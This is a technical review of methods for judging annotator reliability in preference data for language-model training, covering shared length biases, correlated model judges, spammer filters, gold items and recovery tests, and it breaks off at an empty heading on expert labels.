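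Cai and Li use EM to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, then infer each user's attentiveness. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the numbers of users and labels grow, provided that μ is known and shared and some technical conditions hold. To test the method, they simulated 400 users who each labelled 50 pairs, using a reward model to represent a fully attentive user. They then trained a language model with DPO, either on all the labels or on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by one to six percentage points in all four settings.

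The gap between the two models affects how well this works:

| Probability that model A's reply is better | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models are equally good, attentive users choose A half the time, like random clickers, so the filter can't tell them apart. A wide gap between the models makes the two groups easy to distinguish. With 50 labels from a random clicker, the standard error of η is about 0.15 when μ is 0.98 and 0.29 when μ is 0.74. But the language model may learn less from very weak rejected replies. Cai and Li consider the moderate gap best overall, although the filtered win rates are the same.

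The most doubtful assumption is that μ is the same for everyone. Suppose a user mostly asks easy questions, so that model A's reply is better only 60% of the time. If the company assumes 74%, this user will seem to have an attentiveness of about 0.4 even if they read every reply carefully. Someone who likes the weaker model's style will also look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the questions into account, which would help more with differences in questions than with differences in taste. They have not tested the method on real users. A company that does could first use the estimates to choose which labels to check, before discarding anyone's data.

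## Shared errors and disagreement that is not error

Collecting more labels makes a reliability estimate more precise, but the estimate can still be wrong if the model's assumptions are false. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that annotators' errors are conditionally independent and that each comparison has a single true answer, but preference data often violates both assumptions.

### How a shared bias can pass for accuracy

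Suppose annotators A, B and C each choose the longer of two replies 95% of the time, regardless of which is better. Annotator D reads carefully and is right 90% of the time. If the longer reply is better in 60% of pairs, A, B and C are each right only 59% of the time.

Any two of A, B and C agree on 90.5% of pairs, and each of them agrees with D on 57.2%. From these rates, the one-coin model estimates that A, B and C are 95% accurate and that D is 58% accurate. In effect, it treats the longer reply as the correct answer. When D alone prefers the shorter reply, the model gives odds of about 5,000 to 1 that the longer one is better, although the true odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the shorter one.

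No statistical test of these labels could reveal the mistake. A, B and C rarely choose the shorter reply, and they do so independently of each other, so the labels fit the model perfectly when length is substituted for quality.

Biased annotators don't have to be in the majority to cause this problem. If two people choose the longer reply 95% of the time and three careful people are each 80% accurate, the labels are more probable under a model that assumes the longer reply is always better. But in this case the developer can detect that something is wrong, because any two of the careful annotators agree on 68% of reply pairs, while the fitted model predicts about 51%.

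### Evidence on human annotators

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a shared error of this kind among crowdworkers. They told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, and underestimated it more when the answer sounded assertive.

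Inattention does not easily explain this. In an earlier experiment in the same study, crowdworkers passed an attention check over 97% of the time. They also agreed well on factual errors, with a score of 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Style Over Substance* (2023) found that human judges often favoured longer answers, and that expert annotators showed the least bias. Crowdworkers gave similar ratings to several kinds of answer that contained factual errors, which suggests they did little fact-checking. Annotators can also pick up the same errors from a shared source. *Max-MIG* (2019) shows that methods assuming independent mistakes give biased results when junior experts have all taken advice from the same senior expert. A misleading example in a project's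 labelling guidelines could have the same effect.

High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, even among specialists. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,530 comparisons of legal work from practising lawyers and warns that people may agree because they respond to the same surface cues.

### Difficulty and goodness-of-fit tests

Annotators' errors can be correlated even if the annotators share no bias, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and every annotator is right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, for an average accuracy of 75%. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, two annotators agree on 70.5% of pairs. From that rate, the agreement formula gives an accuracy of 82%, which overestimates every annotator's accuracy by 7 percentage points.

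The pattern of votes can reveal the problem. With five such annotators, 42% of pairs get a unanimous vote and 32% split 3–2, while a one-coin model in which everyone is 82% accurate predicts 37% and 22%.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, use this idea in a posterior predictive check. They fit a model, use it to simulate new datasets, and compare those with the real one. A p-value near zero means the simulations almost never match the real data on the chosen measure. They apply the check to five dentists' ratings of about 4,000 X-rays, and their measures are the number of positive votes from each dentist and the number for each X-ray.

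| Model | p-value, votes per dentist | p-value, votes per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | 0.462 | below 0.001 |
| One accuracy per dentist, with difficulty | 0.074 | below 0.001 |
| Dawid-Skene with difficulty | 0.468 | 0.218 |
| The same, with discrimination | 0.046 | 0.289 |
| The same, with discrimination and guessing | 0.120 | 0.010 |

The Dawid-Skene model reproduced how often each dentist reported decay, but not how the votes were distributed across X-rays. Subtracting a difficulty value for each X-ray from the log-odds of a correct rating fixed this, as long as each dentist still had separate accuracies for healthy and decayed teeth. The larger models add terms for discrimination, which measures how sharply an item separates good annotators from bad ones, and guessing, which allows for lucky answers. Han and colleagues count both larger models as passing too, but each fails one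 of the two tests at the usual 5% threshold.

They found a similar problem in ratings from nearly 200 crowdworkers, who judged whether one sentence implied another. The Dawid-Skene model predicted more items with evenly split votes than there actually were. Neither dataset contains preferences, and score-based models such as Crowd-BT already allow for some variation in difficulty, but the check is easy to run on any dataset with several labels per pair. Passing it would not rule out a bias that most annotators share, as the length example shows.

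### Nine model judges with about two independent votes

Developers increasingly replace or supplement human annotators with language models, whose errors can be strongly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and every vote counts in full.

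Kohli tested nine models from seven companies as judges on 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets, and counted the majority answer from 100 people as correct. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. They had 2.35 and 2.48 on the other two datasets, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies.

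On the main dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. The Dawid-Skene model did slightly worse than majority vote, at 70.7%. On RewardBench, both methods were right 92.7% of the time. Using only one model from each company reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

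The simulation allowed for three levels of difficulty, which explained only 6.8% of the gap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and different items may be hard for models. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same datasets are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but this is weak evidence about whether people share biases. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from all the answers to each item, which discards information about which annotators tend to make the same mistakes. And because the majority answer counts as correct, an error that most people make doesn't count as an error.

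### Modelling the dependence

One remedy is to estimate which judges tend to vote together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with a model from physics. If Jj is 1 when judge j votes for the first option and 0 otherwise, then for each true answer y,

P(votes | y) is proportional to exp(Σj hj(y) × Jj + Σj<k Wjk(y) × Jj × Jk).

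The number hj sets how readily judge j votes for the first option. The coupling Wjk is positive if judges j and k vote for that option together more often than the true answer explains. If every coupling is zero, this is the Dawid-Skene model. If the couplings are the same for both true answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for redundant judges. If the couplings differ, the best rule also depends on which judges agree with each other.

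Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method on six language-model judges, fitting it with EM and without using the correct answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings | Ising, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

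These gains are more encouraging than Kohli's results, where no stable weighting method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting. The two studies used different tasks, and Kohli did not test an Ising model.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited judges who are each better than chance, assuming independence can leave a constant share of errors while the best rule's error rate falls to zero. Their proof relies on judges agreeing more strongly under one true answer than under the other. This is less likely in preference comparisons with a random display order. Swapping the two replies changes the true answer from left to right but doesn't change which judges agree, so the couplings should be the same for both answers unless judges favour a side. If the couplings are the same, the simpler weighted vote is enough.

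The method is harder to apply to a large human crowd. Six judges have 15 couplings, and in these experiments they all labelled every item. MultiPref's 227 annotators would have 25,651, and most pairs of annotators have few or no comparisons in common. A developer could instead fit one coupling for each group of annotators with the same training or employer. Neither approach would fix the length example, where the labels already fit a model with no couplings.

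### When dissent reflects different values

The labels in that example could also have come from annotators who want different things. Suppose A, B and C share a taste in replies and follow it 95% of the time. D has a different taste and follows it 90% of the time, and the two tastes favour the same reply on 60% of pairs. D then agrees with the others' taste on 58% of pairs, so the model's estimates are the same as before. Under log-odds weights, D's vote has a weight of 0.32 and each of the others' votes has a weight of 2.94.

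If D represents a quarter of a chatbot's users, the pooled labels would barely reflect what that quarter wants. Liu and colleagues warn that treating varied annotators as homogeneous can bias the reward and produce a model poorly suited to its intended users. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing annotators who reflect the target population and publishing their individual labels, so that later users of the data can model the variation.

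Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether filters for careless annotators also remove people with unusual opinions. They needed datasets that kept the labels of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and the dataset's creators flagged 19 of the raters as spammers. In a survey about crowdwork, 207 workers answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale, and the survey's creators flagged 40 of the workers as spammers.

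Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by three measures of reliability and removed progressively more of the lowest-ranked. The first measure was an annotator's average kappa with everyone else. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but adjusts for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is closely related to the Dawid-Skene model and treats each label as either the true answer or a product of the annotator's own spamming pattern.

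The filters identified spammers most accurately when they removed 2% to 4% of annotators. On the survey, no filter did better than assuming that nobody was a spammer. MACE and kappa beat that baseline on DICES-350, but removing 4% of its 123 annotators means removing only five people, which leaves at least 14 of the 19 spammers. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average ratings tended to move away from those of the genuine annotators.

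Most spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's. The ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their labels were less random than those of genuine annotators. In simulations, kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE all identified random clickers well, but kappa and CrowdTruth failed to identify spammers who always gave the most common answer. MACE found all of these spammers on DICES-350 but did badly on the survey.

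This weakness matters less when the options in each comparison are shown in random order, because someone who always clicks left then agrees with other people only about half the time. There is still a risk of removing annotators who genuinely disagree. Some flags may also be wrong, since they came from attention checks and manual review, and few spammers admit to spamming.

### What the labels are for

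Whether pooling is legitimate depends on what annotators are supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the evidence role, they provide information about a fact or a community's views. In the authority role, a representative group of annotators has a right to help decide how the system behaves.

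The table gives Coyne's examples and advice on pooling. The last column considers what this means for reliability models.

| Role | Example | How to pool | Use of a reliability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | One answer is usually enough | Suitable if it measures agreement with the developer |
| Evidence about a fact | Is a medication dose correct? | One answer is usually enough | Suitable if most annotators don't share the same errors |
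| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | Keep the share of people who gave each answer | Only for finding careless annotators |
| Authority | Should a chatbot take a position on a political controversy? | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point | Only for finding careless annotators |

If annotator D disagrees with everyone about a medication dose, D or the others must be wrong, and it makes sense to ask who is more reliable. But if the question is whether lyrics are offensive, D's answer is part of what the developer wants to measure. And if annotators have authority over the outcome, weighting their votes by estimated reliability would give the most power to people who usually side with the majority.

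In the extension role, even a difference in taste is an error, because the goal is to reproduce the developer's judgement. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, their 2022 model, to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But the Dawid-Skene model estimates agreement with the crowd's consensus, which may differ from the developer's view, so the developer should anchor it with their own answers to some of the pairs.

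Coyne's scheme is difficult to apply because a single preference label often combines several of these questions. Someone who prefers one reply may be responding to its accuracy, tone and politics at once. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate labels for each quality, with annotators, instructions and pooling rules suited to each. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each quality should count. Coyne points out that developers who train on a single overall label also make this decision, but implicitly.

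### Labels without a stable preference

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels reflect neither an error nor a difference in values, because the annotator has no stable preference. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies out of 100, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, annotators' scores for reworded versions of the same prompt differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

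The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where the content gave no basis for a preference. In another 14, they thought the annotator had constructed a preference from whatever seemed most important at the time. The cases were selected for being inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how common either problem is.

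In PluriHarms, annotators with above-median inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A consistency filter could then favour strict annotators. The researchers say it is unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

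Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these cases need different treatments, not just more parameters in the noise model. For example, non-attitudes should be excluded, while questions that prompt people to construct preferences should be redesigned. For pairwise comparisons, a score-based model already handles the simplest case. If nobody cares which of two greetings is better, the votes should split about evenly and the fitted score gap will be close to zero. The labels do more harm when people without a preference all follow the same cue, such as wording or length.

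### How to tell the cases apart

A developer who sees only the original labels from A, B, C and D can't tell whether D is careless, the others are biased towards length, or D has different tastes. Additional questions can distinguish these cases. The table shows the expected results, assuming the annotators are as accurate on factual questions as in the examples above.

| Explanation | D gives the same answer again | D agrees with a similar dissenter | D is right on factual questions | A, B and C are right on factual questions |
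|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is careless | 51% | 51% | 58% | 95% |
| A, B and C favour length | 82% | 82% | 90% | 59% |
| D has different tastes | 82% | 82% | 90% | 95% |

The simplest way to detect carelessness is to ask the same person the same question twice. Over 40 repeated pairs, a careless D would match their earlier answer about 21 times and a careful D about 33 times. The developer should swap the two replies the second time, since otherwise someone who always clicks left would appear perfectly consistent. Comparing annotators on the same pairs is also better than using a fixed cut-off, because even people judging replies to their own questions often change their minds when the two replies seem almost equally good.

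Consistency does not show that an annotator is right or has understood the question. Someone who always chooses the longer reply will pass the consistency test. So will someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

Clustering can identify dissenters who have something in common. Two careful annotators with the same unusual taste would agree on about 41 of 50 shared pairs, while a model that assigns each of them 58% accuracy predicts 26. Crowd-PrefRL found minority groups by clustering voting weights, but comparing annotators directly is more informative when they share enough pairs. A cluster may reflect shared values, knowledge that others lack or a common mistake, so a developer should read some of the disputed pairs before deciding how to treat the cluster.

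To help with that decision, the developer can ask annotators which reply contains a factual error and, separately, which one they would rather receive. If two groups agree on the first question but not the second, their disagreement is probably about values. The developer can then use the factual labels in a reliability model, and for the preference labels either keep the vote shares or train a separate model for each group.

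People don't always judge such questions separately, however. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators replies that belonged to a different prompt. The annotators marked these replies as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, examples and training would partly reduce this effect. Asking each annotator about only one quality may also help.

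A developer can test for a specific bias by changing one feature of a reply while keeping the content the same, for instance by making it longer without adding information. If annotators then prefer it more often, length is influencing their labels. That is an error if they were asked to pick the more accurate reply, but it may be a genuine preference if they were asked which one they would rather read.

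## Checking reliability estimates against known answers

To check whether an annotator with an estimated accuracy of 85% is really right 85% of the time, a developer needs comparisons whose correct answers are known independently of the labels. Follow-up questions can explain why annotators disagree, but they don't show whether the estimate is right.

| Source of truth | What it can show | What it leaves open |
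|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotators | Whether the fitting procedure recovers the error rates that produced the labels | Whether real people make errors of that kind |
| Gold items | How accurate each real annotator is on those items | Accuracy on other kinds of item |
| Tasks with objective answers | Whether the model copes with real people's errors | Whether it also works for judgements of quality |
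| Expert labels | How far annotators agree with specialists on the actual task | Who is right when experts disagree |

Deep Crowd-BT and TriTrust-PBRL were tested only on simulated annotators. Simulation results depend heavily on how the designer sets up those annotators. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, the Dawid-Skene model beat majority vote by six to seven percentage points in the main simulation. The gain was 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotator was adversarial, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms.

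Simulating one's own project is more informative. The developer keeps the real assignment of pairs to annotators, draws new labels from the fitted model, and fits the model again. Comparing the new estimates with the original ones shows how precise the originals could be with this much data if every assumption were true.

### Measuring the errors

The most direct way to check reliability estimates is to average their absolute differences from the true values. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the annotators, so it can be high even when the estimates are far off. That is good enough for deciding whom to retrain first, but not for weighting votes. Suppose four annotators are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and a model estimates 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The rank correlation is 1, but the average error is 7.5 percentage points. If votes are weighted by the log-odds of these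 estimates, the weakest annotator's vote counts half as much as the best one's, when it should count less than a fifth as much.

Noise in the measured accuracies also limits how high an ordinary correlation can be. Suppose annotators' true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the developer tests each annotator on 20 gold items. Even perfect reliability estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.76 with the measured accuracies. With 100 gold items each, the limit is 0.93.

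A model's inferred answers are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers to which it assigns a 90% chance of being right are right. Correlated errors make a model overconfident. In the earlier example, every annotator was right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, and the agreement formula put their accuracy at 82%. With that estimate, a model gives the majority in a 3–2 vote an 82% chance of being right, but the true figure is 56%. For unanimous votes, the model predicts about one error in 2,000, but the true rate is one in 46. Checking 50 pairs with 3–2 votes would be enough to reveal the overconfidence, because the 26-point gap is much larger than the standard error of seven points.

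Paun and colleagues found that discarding the answers a model was least confident about raised accuracy for every model and dataset they tested this way. The confidence values are therefore useful for ranking answers, though the probabilities themselves could still be too high.

To measure the model's gain over majority vote, specialists need to judge only the pairs on which the two methods disagree, because the other pairs don't affect the gain. Suppose the methods disagree on 60 of 1,000 pairs, and specialists find that the model is right on 40 of those and majority vote on 20. The gain is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. With 200 pairs and the same rates, the standard error would be 1.7 points, too large to show that the model helps.

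### How much a score on gold items reveals

If an annotator gets a share a of n gold items right, a 95% interval for their true accuracy is approximately

(a + z²/2n ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This is the Wilson interval, which is more accurate than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" when n is small or a is near 1.

| Gold items right | Score | 95% interval |
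|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 200 of 250 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

An annotator who gets 16 of 20 gold items right could be excellent or little better than random. The ideal weight for their vote could be anywhere from 0.32 to 2.44. Even after 100 gold items at the same accuracy, it could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.90.

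Chance also affects who passes a fixed mark. If a developer requires 16 correct answers on 20 gold items, an annotator whose true accuracy is 80% fails 37% of the time, while someone with 60% accuracy passes 5% of the time. If 200 annotators are all 80% accurate, about six of them will get 12 or fewer right by chance. A low score is therefore a reason to give someone more gold items before dismissing them.

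Few projects can give each annotator 100 gold items. An annotator who labels 400 pairs, 5% of them gold, sees only 20 gold items. It is usually more practical to estimate individual reliabilities from all the shared pairs and use the gold items to check the estimates for groups of annotators. Suppose the model estimates that ten annotators are each near 90% reliable, and each has labelled 20 different gold items. Together they have 200 gold labels, which give a standard error of about two points for the group's accuracy. If all ten label the same 20 items, the standard error is larger, because one unusually hard item affects everybody.

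### Writing and hiding gold comparisons

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, describe adding items with known labels as a common way to find spammers. This is harder with preferences, because the correct answer must follow from the instructions and not from taste. One solution is to copy a good reply and add a defect to the copy, such as a wrong dose, a bug in a program or an ignored instruction. The developer should then reword the copy, since two almost identical replies would look like a test. Making the defective reply the longer one in half the pairs also shows which annotators favour longer replies.

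Another solution is to have several specialists judge real pairs independently, and keep only the pairs where they agree and can explain their choice. These pairs look natural, but selecting them this way favours easy ones. Suppose half of all pairs are easy and half are hard, and an annotator is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Their true accuracy is 77.5%, but a test made only of easy pairs would estimate it at 95%, which would more than double the weight of their votes.

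Gold items should match the difficulty of the ordinary work, or the developer should weight the results by how common each level of difficulty is in that work. How evenly annotators split on a pair is a reasonable guide to its difficulty, but the gap in quality between the two chatbots may not be. In MultiPref, Jha found that the expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of items when the chatbots were closely matched and on 51% when they were far apart in quality. Very easy gold items are still useful for detecting carelessness, but scores on them measure attention.

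The better reply should also appear equally often on each side. If it is on the left in 16 of 20 gold items, someone who always clicks left will get 80% right. Raykar and Yu avoid this problem with a spammer score of (α + β − 1)², where α is an annotator's accuracy when the left reply is better and β is their accuracy when the right reply is better. Someone who always clicks left has accuracies of 1 and 0, so they score 0. A perfect annotator scores 1, and so does someone who always gives the wrong answer, because reversing their labels gives the correct answers.

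Hiding gold items matters because some annotators work differently when they think they are being tested. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) lists strategies that a single error rate cannot describe, such as answering the first few items carefully and the rest at random. An entry test would miss this, so the developer should mix gold items into the work from beginning to end, matching the other items in format and range of topics. Drawing each person's gold items from a large pool makes it harder for annotators to share the answers. Telling annotators when they got a gold item wrong is useful training, but it reveals the item, so the developer should use a separate set of items for feedback.

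Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that checking agreement between annotators cannot always replace hidden gold items. If honest annotators make no mistakes, an equal number of coordinated adversaries can choose their labels so that no method can tell the two groups apart better than by guessing. This strategy fails when the adversaries are tested on gold items they can't identify.

### Anchoring the model without spoiling the test

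A developer can anchor the model on some gold items by holding their answers fixed during the fit, as *VGGSounder* does. Those items can no longer test the inferred answers, because the model already has the correct ones. With 100 gold items, a developer could anchor on 50 and test on the other 50, but dividing them into five groups of 20 and fitting the model five times uses them more efficiently. Each fit hides the answers of one group and anchors on the other 80 items, so every gold item serves as a test once.

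When testing inferred answers, the developer keeps the annotators' labels on the hidden group in the data, because the model infers the answers from them. The developer should remove these labels as well when testing reliability estimates. Otherwise, a lucky guess on a test item would raise both the annotator's estimated reliability and their measured accuracy, making the two agree more closely than they should.

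Using gold items as anchors doesn't necessarily improve the answers much. A 2017 comparison of 17 methods started several of the methods from annotators' scores on 20 gold items. This changed the Dawid-Skene model's accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.2 percentage points on four datasets. The one-coin model gained seven points on one dataset, where it had done worse than majority vote without the gold scores. Only one of the four datasets had a real gold test, and the researchers simulated the others by resampling each annotator's own answers. If the main model already has a good starting point and plenty of labels, it is probably better to keep most of the gold items for testing.

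### RE-PO's recovery test

Cao and colleagues tested whether RE-PO recovers annotator reliabilities that they had set. They used UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from AI models, and treated GPT-4o's labels as correct. They made a copy of the dataset for each simulated annotator, randomly flipped a controlled share of the labels in each copy, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on the result.

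If the original labels matched GPT-4o's 80% of the time, for example, flipping a random quarter of them would lower the match to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. RE-PO should then estimate a reliability near 0.65. With one annotator, the estimates stayed close to the true values as the flip rate rose. In the test with two annotators, only the second one's labels were flipped, at increasing rates. RE-PO's estimate stayed stable for the first annotator and fell along with the second one's true reliability. Cao and colleagues plot these results but don't give figures for the estimation error.

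The test shows that RE-PO's fitting procedure, which uses small batches and running averages, can produce roughly correct estimates. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, and the experiment had neither.

This test cannot show that real annotators make random errors, because the researchers added the random errors themselves. Each flip was equally likely on every pair, whatever the replies contained, as RE-PO's likelihood assumes. A language model can't predict these flips from the text, so the flipped labels stand out. But if an annotator always prefers the longer reply, the model can learn that preference and then treat the annotator's mistakes as correct. In the length example from the previous section, RE-PO could pass this test and still rate the three biased annotators above the careful one.

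The test also counts a mistake as correct if GPT-4o and the AI models that labelled UltraFeedback both make it. The two simulated annotators start from the same labels and share any errors in them, so they differ considerably from two people who judged the pairs separately.

A developer can make a recovery test harder by adding errors that break the model's assumptions. One simulated annotator might always choose the longer reply, three might share a misconception about one topic, and others might make most of their errors on close pairs. The developer still knows the true reliabilities, so they can measure how far each kind of error moves the estimates from the true values.

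Changing the starting values is another useful check. On MultiPref, the estimates for most annotators moved closer to 1 as Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99. The exact estimate for a typical annotator therefore depends partly on the starting value, and a developer shouldn't read much into a difference between 0.93 and 0.96.

### Tests with real annotators

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues ran an early test in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already labelled, collecting ten answers per item. Two of the tasks were deciding whether one sentence implies another and saying which of two events came first. For these two, they estimated each worker's error rates from some of the expert answers, then used those rates to weight the workers' votes on the remaining items.

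Averaged over crowds of two to ten, the weighted vote beat majority vote by 4.0 percentage points on the first task and 3.4 on the second. Part of this gain comes from crowds of even size, where majority vote breaks ties at random and a weighted vote can follow the better worker. The method also learned from expert answers, whereas the Dawid-Skene model infers error rates from agreement among workers.

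Later comparisons tested the Dawid-Skene model without giving it any of the known answers. The table combines results from Paun and colleagues, the 2017 comparison, and Jagabathula and colleagues, who used the model's two-coin version.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Difference in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of documents, four answers | 54.2% | 61.3% | +7.1 | 2017 comparison |
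| Phrases in texts, from an online game | 88% | 94% | +6 | Paun and colleagues |
| Whether two products are the same | 89.7% | 93.7% | +4.0 | 2017 comparison |
| A dataset called task2 | 64.2% | 67.0% | +2.8 | Jagabathula and colleagues |
| Sentiment of tweets about a company | 93.3% | 96.0% | +2.7 | 2017 comparison |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 90% | 92% | +2 | Paun and colleagues |
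| Sentiment of other tweets | 69.6% | 71.2% | +1.6 | Jagabathula and colleagues |
| Which event came first | 93.9% | 94.1% | +0.2 | Jagabathula and colleagues |
| Adult content of websites, four answers | 36.04% | 36.05% | 0.0 | 2017 comparison |
| Meaning of a word | 99% | 99% | 0 | Paun and colleagues |
| Relevance of documents, two answers | 74.3% | 70.2% | −4.1 | Jagabathula and colleagues |

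The model did better by more than a point on seven of the 11 datasets, made almost no difference on three and did worse on one. The median gain was two points. No improvement was possible on word meanings, because every annotator was more than 95% accurate and each item had ten labels.

On the dataset where the model was less accurate than the other method, the true answer was "relevant" for 83% of items, so always giving that answer would have been more accurate than either method. Some workers had labelled only one item. A few others seem to have distorted the fit, since removing six of them raised the model's accuracy to 81.2%.

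The gains on preference labels may be smaller. Workers who compared products were good at recognizing when two products differed but poor at recognizing when they were the same, which suits a model with two accuracies per person. When the display order is random, preference labels are closer to the one-coin model, which has one accuracy per person. In the 2017 comparison, the one-coin model beat majority vote by 3.1 points on products and 1.8 on company tweets, but did 6.0 points worse on the four-answer relevance task. On pairwise comparisons, reliability models ranked faces by age and texts by reading difficulty only 0.2 to 2 points more accurately than ordinary Bradley-Terry.

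The starting point for EM can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. On the task of ordering events, EM from a spectral start labeled 56.1% of items correctly, compared with 94.1% for ordinary EM. Removing seven workers raised the spectral version to 94.2%. A developer whose model produces labels that differ from the majority vote on a large share of items should try other starting points before trusting them.

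The open-source library Crowd-Kit makes it easy to run standard methods side by side. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) takes most of its baselines from Crowd-Kit, including majority vote and Dawid-Skene.

### Checking the annotators as well as the answers

Paun and colleagues also tested how well the models estimate each annotator's accuracy. They compared the share of an annotator's labels that matched the inferred answers with the share that matched the gold answers. On sentence implication, the correlation between the two shares was 0.89 for the Dawid-Skene model and 0.78 for majority vote. On the online game, it was 0.88 and 0.77. On the other two datasets, the methods did about equally well, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.92.

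The results are encouraging, but both shares come from the same labels, so an annotator's lucky guesses raise both. The correlations measure how well a model estimates an annotator's past accuracy, and it would probably predict their future accuracy somewhat less well.

The game also had a list of seven players who had admitted to spamming and 19 established good players. Both methods estimated the spammers' accuracies almost perfectly. For the good players, the correlation was 0.99 with the Dawid-Skene model and 0.65 with majority vote. Spammers' accuracies were easy to estimate because the spammers nearly always gave the most common answer, which also made some of them fairly accurate. Their median accuracy was 55%, but the most accurate spammer reached about 74% and the least accurate good players were below 60%, so an accuracy cut-off would have misclassified some players.

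Jagabathula and colleagues look for adversarial annotators without assuming a particular pattern of errors. When an item has received both possible answers, their simpler method assigns one penalty point to each answer and splits it equally among the people who gave that answer. If four annotators choose A and one chooses B, the annotator who chose B gets a full point and the others get a quarter point each. The method treats annotators with high average penalties as suspected adversaries.

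In simulations with about 30 adversaries among 100 annotators, the ten annotators with the highest penalties were removed. Between 70% and 94% of those removed were either adversaries or honest annotators who had been right less than 85% of the time. Removing ten annotators at random would already have scored roughly 50%, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Annotators who clicked at random were easier to find than those who always gave the same answer.

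On the five real datasets, the best filter raised the accuracy of EM by 11 points on the two-answer relevance task and by less than two points on each of the other four. These figures are optimistic because Jagabathula and colleagues tried removing one to ten workers and reported the result for whichever number worked best against the true answers, a choice that a developer without gold items could not make. For subjective questions, they define the truth as the majority's opinion, so on preference data the method would penalise people with unusual tastes.

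### Expert labels as the truth

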